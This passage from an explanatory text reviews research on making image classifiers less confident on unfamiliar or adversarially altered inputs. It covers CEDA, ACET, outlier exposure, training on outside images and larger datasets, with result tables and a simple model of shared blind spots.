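With ten classes, the logarithm is 0 when the network is certain and −2.30 when it gives each class 10%, so training pushes the network to give every class the same probability when the input is noise. The team set λ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise.

Before each update, the second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches near each noise image for the version that gets the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies the penalty to that version. This is like adversarial training, but it starts from noise instead of training images and trains the model to have low confidence instead of giving a correct label.

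The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was generated the same way as in training. The altered noise came from a longer search than the one ACET uses during training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
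| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classroom photographs | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet photographs, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

CEDA worked perfectly on noise but failed when someone searched near the noise images for inputs that would make the model confident. ACET fixed this, and its error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was no higher than that of standard training (8.44% compared with 8.87%). Both methods also did much better than standard training on images of house numbers, although neither had trained on any.

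However, neither method made any real difference on CIFAR-100, classrooms or ImageNet photographs. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a structure similar to the training images. On MNIST, ACET reduced average confidence on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 23.9%, but only from 82.1% to 75.2% on handwritten characters from the EMNIST dataset. Networks trained on noise thus remained confident about the unfamiliar inputs that most resemble their training data, which are often the ones a deployed classifier is likely to receive.

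ACET also lowered confidence on small-perturbation adversarial examples, from 100% to 63.3% on CIFAR-10, although its training included none. The team had not fully expected this, because these images are close to ordinary ones.

### What a guarantee can cover

ACET doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the data, because the networks still use ReLU and eventually become certain as an input is scaled up. With ACET on CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues needed to multiply uniform noise by a median of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, compared with 8.1 after ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the median was 9.9 with or without ACET. When they clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, the ACET networks' confidence stayed above 95% for 3.4% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN, but for none on MNIST or CIFAR-100. After ordinary training, the share was over 98% on all four datasets.

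A guarantee requires a different kind of model. Hein and colleagues prove one for a radial basis function network in which every training example contributes to the scores, with an influence that fades with distance. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest training example and K the number of classes. Every class gets a probability within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) × log[α / log(1 + Kε)]

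γ sets how quickly the influence fades, and α is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the condition holds at distances of about 2.64 or more, where no class can get more than 11% confidence. Making α a hundred times larger raises that distance only to 3.40, because the influence fades so fast.

But such networks generalise poorly. Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to prove something similar for a class of neural networks. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) took up that goal. Hendrycks and colleagues credit Meinke and Hein with proposing a harder test for detectors, in which a search first optimises uniform noise to fool the detector.

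A simple construction shows how a limit can hold whatever the network's weights are. Suppose a separate model gives each image a closeness score w, which is near 1 for images like the training data and near 0 for images far from them. The final probability of class k is then

p(k) = w × softmax probability of k + (1 − w) × 1/K

The top class can never get a probability above w + (1 − w)/K, where w is the closeness model's score and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and w = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%, even if softmax gives one class a probability of 100%. The limit is only useful when w is small. If the closeness model gives an unfamiliar photograph a score of 0.9, the network's confidence can still reach 91%. This kind of guarantee therefore works well for static and extreme inputs, but for unfamiliar photographs it depends on how reliably the closeness model gives them low scores.

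### Real photographs as outliers

Training on noise does little to help with unfamiliar photographs, so an alternative is to train on photographs of things outside the classifier's categories. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call their version outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They first used images distorted with noise as the outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. They then used large, varied collections of real images.

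The method starts with a trained classifier and continues its training with a second term in the loss:

loss = average of −log p(correct class) on familiar images + λ × average of −(1/K) × [log p(1) + … + log p(K)] on outliers

The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, which makes it 2.30 with ten classes. If the network instead gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly, the term is 6.12. For images, the team chose a λ of 0.5 so that the effect on ordinary accuracy was negligible.

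For networks trained on small images, the team took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, after removing all CIFAR images. For the other networks, it used ImageNet-22K without the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team tested each network on several other sets of unfamiliar images that it had not used for training or tuning. The table shows how many familiar images the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

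| Classifier trained on | False alarms without outlier exposure | False alarms with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, small images) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Text classifiers improved too. On a task that sorts questions into 50 types, false alarms fell from 43.5% to 0.8% at a threshold that caught 90% of unfamiliar inputs. The outliers were sentences from Wikipedia.

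This is good evidence that adding training data can protect a classifier against inputs unlike the ones added. For example, the house-number classifier learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs, although the outliers it trained on were ordinary web images. Variety seems to be the reason, because the team found real, varied images more useful than artificial ones generated near the classifier's decision boundary, like those used to train the confidence-calibrated classifier described earlier. The method needed only a small fraction of the 80 million images.

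However, nobody had altered the test images to fool the retrained networks. Such alterations can matter a lot. For example, CEDA reduced a network's confidence on noise to the minimum but failed when a search altered the noise to raise that confidence.

Hendrycks, who was also lead author of the outlier exposure paper, and colleagues left the method out of their ImageNet-A study because its developers had not got it to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Using synthetic images, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that other detectors also performed poorly on ImageNet networks. Good results on small images are therefore weak evidence that a detector will be reliable on large ones.

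### Outside images altered to fool the network

Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 images and of 5,000 photographs from an outside dataset, which they put in an extra background class. They chose 5,000 to match the size of each CIFAR-10 class.

The table shows how often an attack made the network assign an outside image to a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. To succeed, an altered image had to avoid the background class as well as reach the chosen one. In the last row, the team added 5,000 images from each of the four datasets. (For noise with no added images, the paper gives 87.9% in one table and 88.6% in another.)

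| Images added in training | MNIST digits | ImageNet photographs | VOC12 photographs | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST | 0% | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 5.5% | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 5.1% | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 6.6% | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
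| All four | 0% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

Adding a dataset to the training data protected against attacks that started from that dataset's images, although for VOC12 the success rate fell only to 32.2%. The effect on attacks that started from other datasets varied a lot. Adding VOC12 photographs cut the success rate on ImageNet photographs by almost two-thirds, while adding digits barely changed the results for photographs. Adding internet photographs almost eliminated successful attacks from that source but didn't reduce those from VOC12. Training on one set of real photographs evidently doesn't always protect against attacks that start from another, and it is hard to tell in advance which datasets will help against which others.

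Adding ImageNet photographs to the training data reduced successful attacks from noise to zero, even though none of the added images were noise. By contrast, Hein and colleagues found that training on noise did not help with photographs. One possible reason is that a network can learn to reject noise by detecting features that photographs lack, but to reject unfamiliar photographs it has to learn more about what belongs to its own classes.

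The protection shrank when the attack could make larger changes. With changes of up to 16 levels, attacks on the network trained with VOC12 images succeeded for 54.5% of ImageNet photographs, 80.7% of VOC12 photographs and all of the noise. Without the added images, the rates were 83.8%, 91.0% and 100%. Even the network trained on all four datasets put 80.2% of altered VOC12 photographs in the chosen class.

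Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell slightly, by at most 1% with one added dataset and 3.1% with all four. Sehwag and colleagues call the results a first step and describe robustness to all outside inputs as the main unsolved problem.

### More photographs and broader photographs

The methods described so far add images that the network should reject or that show known objects in new positions. A developer could instead collect more labelled photographs, and could test whether this helps on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that all fooled a ResNet-50.

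Hendrycks and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by about nine points by training it first on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many labelled photographs as the usual ImageNet. Some architecture changes raised it more. The detection score on ImageNet-O also rose, from 16.20% to 21.86%, but that gain means less because ImageNet-21K contains some of the same images.

They tried three other changes to the data:

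- They trained a network on Places365 and then on ImageNet. Accuracy was 1.56%, lower than with ImageNet alone.
- They trained on copies of ImageNet photographs with textures taken from works of art, so that the network would rely less on texture. Accuracy rose by 0.13 points.
- They continued training an ordinary ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A itself. Accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%.

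The Places365 result fits the earlier finding that final training on ImageNet made the errors of CLIP, ALIGN and BiT more like ResNet-50's. Training a network first on data from another source may not help much if it then learns its final task from the same photographs as other networks.

The last result is more surprising, since the network was trained on the kind of photographs it got wrong. But ImageNet-A has only about 37 photographs per class, so the network had about 30 of each to learn from. The limit on repeated confusions also made the mistakes more varied, so learning that one Persian cat is not a lynx may not help the network with another cat that it mistakes for a candle.

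In their first ImageNet searches, Nguyen and colleagues found it harder to evolve fooling images that the network confidently classified as dogs or cats than fooling images for most other classes. ImageNet has many dog and cat classes, and therefore many more photographs of these animals than of, say, cars. The network may have overfitted less on dogs and cats as a result, in which case larger datasets would make fooling harder. But the search may also have been harder because these classes are so similar. When a pattern suggests several breeds, softmax divides the probability among them, so a confident result requires a pattern that suggests only one. In that case, the protection comes from the number of similar classes, and more photographs of the same classes might not help. The experiment did not separate the two explanations.

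### Coverage and the mistakes that remain

Added data can correct a mistake only if some of it exposes the pattern behind that mistake. Ordinary photographs leave large gaps, including unusual poses. Alcorn and colleagues took odd poses of a phone, a school bus and a garbage truck and used AlexNet's internal features to find the most similar photographs among the roughly 1,300 training images in each class. The closest matches mostly looked quite different from the odd poses, so the network had had little chance to learn those poses.

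A developer can fill a known gap with new training data, but someone who later searches for mistakes will look for the gaps that remain. This probably happened in the repeated rounds on MNIST, where each network learned to reject the earlier fooling images and the search found new ones. ACET instead repeats the search at every step of training, so it held up against a new search near the same kind of noise. It had no effect on classroom photographs, which its search had not covered.

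Suppose the two linear classifiers from earlier, A and B, both learn two misleading patterns from the same data, u and v, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. An input of length 3 along either u or v makes both models 95.3% confident in "frog". Both developers then add images along u and train their models to give each class 50% on them. Both models stop using u, so inputs along u no longer fool them. But the added images contain nothing of v, so the input along v still makes both models 95.3% confident in "frog".

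If the developers add different images, each model can catch some of the other's mistakes, which it could not do when both had learned from the same additions. For example, if model A learns to ignore u and model B learns to ignore v, an input along v fools only A and an input along u fools only B. But a search on both models at once could still find an input that combines the two patterns. An input of length 3 that points halfway between u and v makes each model 89.3% confident in "frog".
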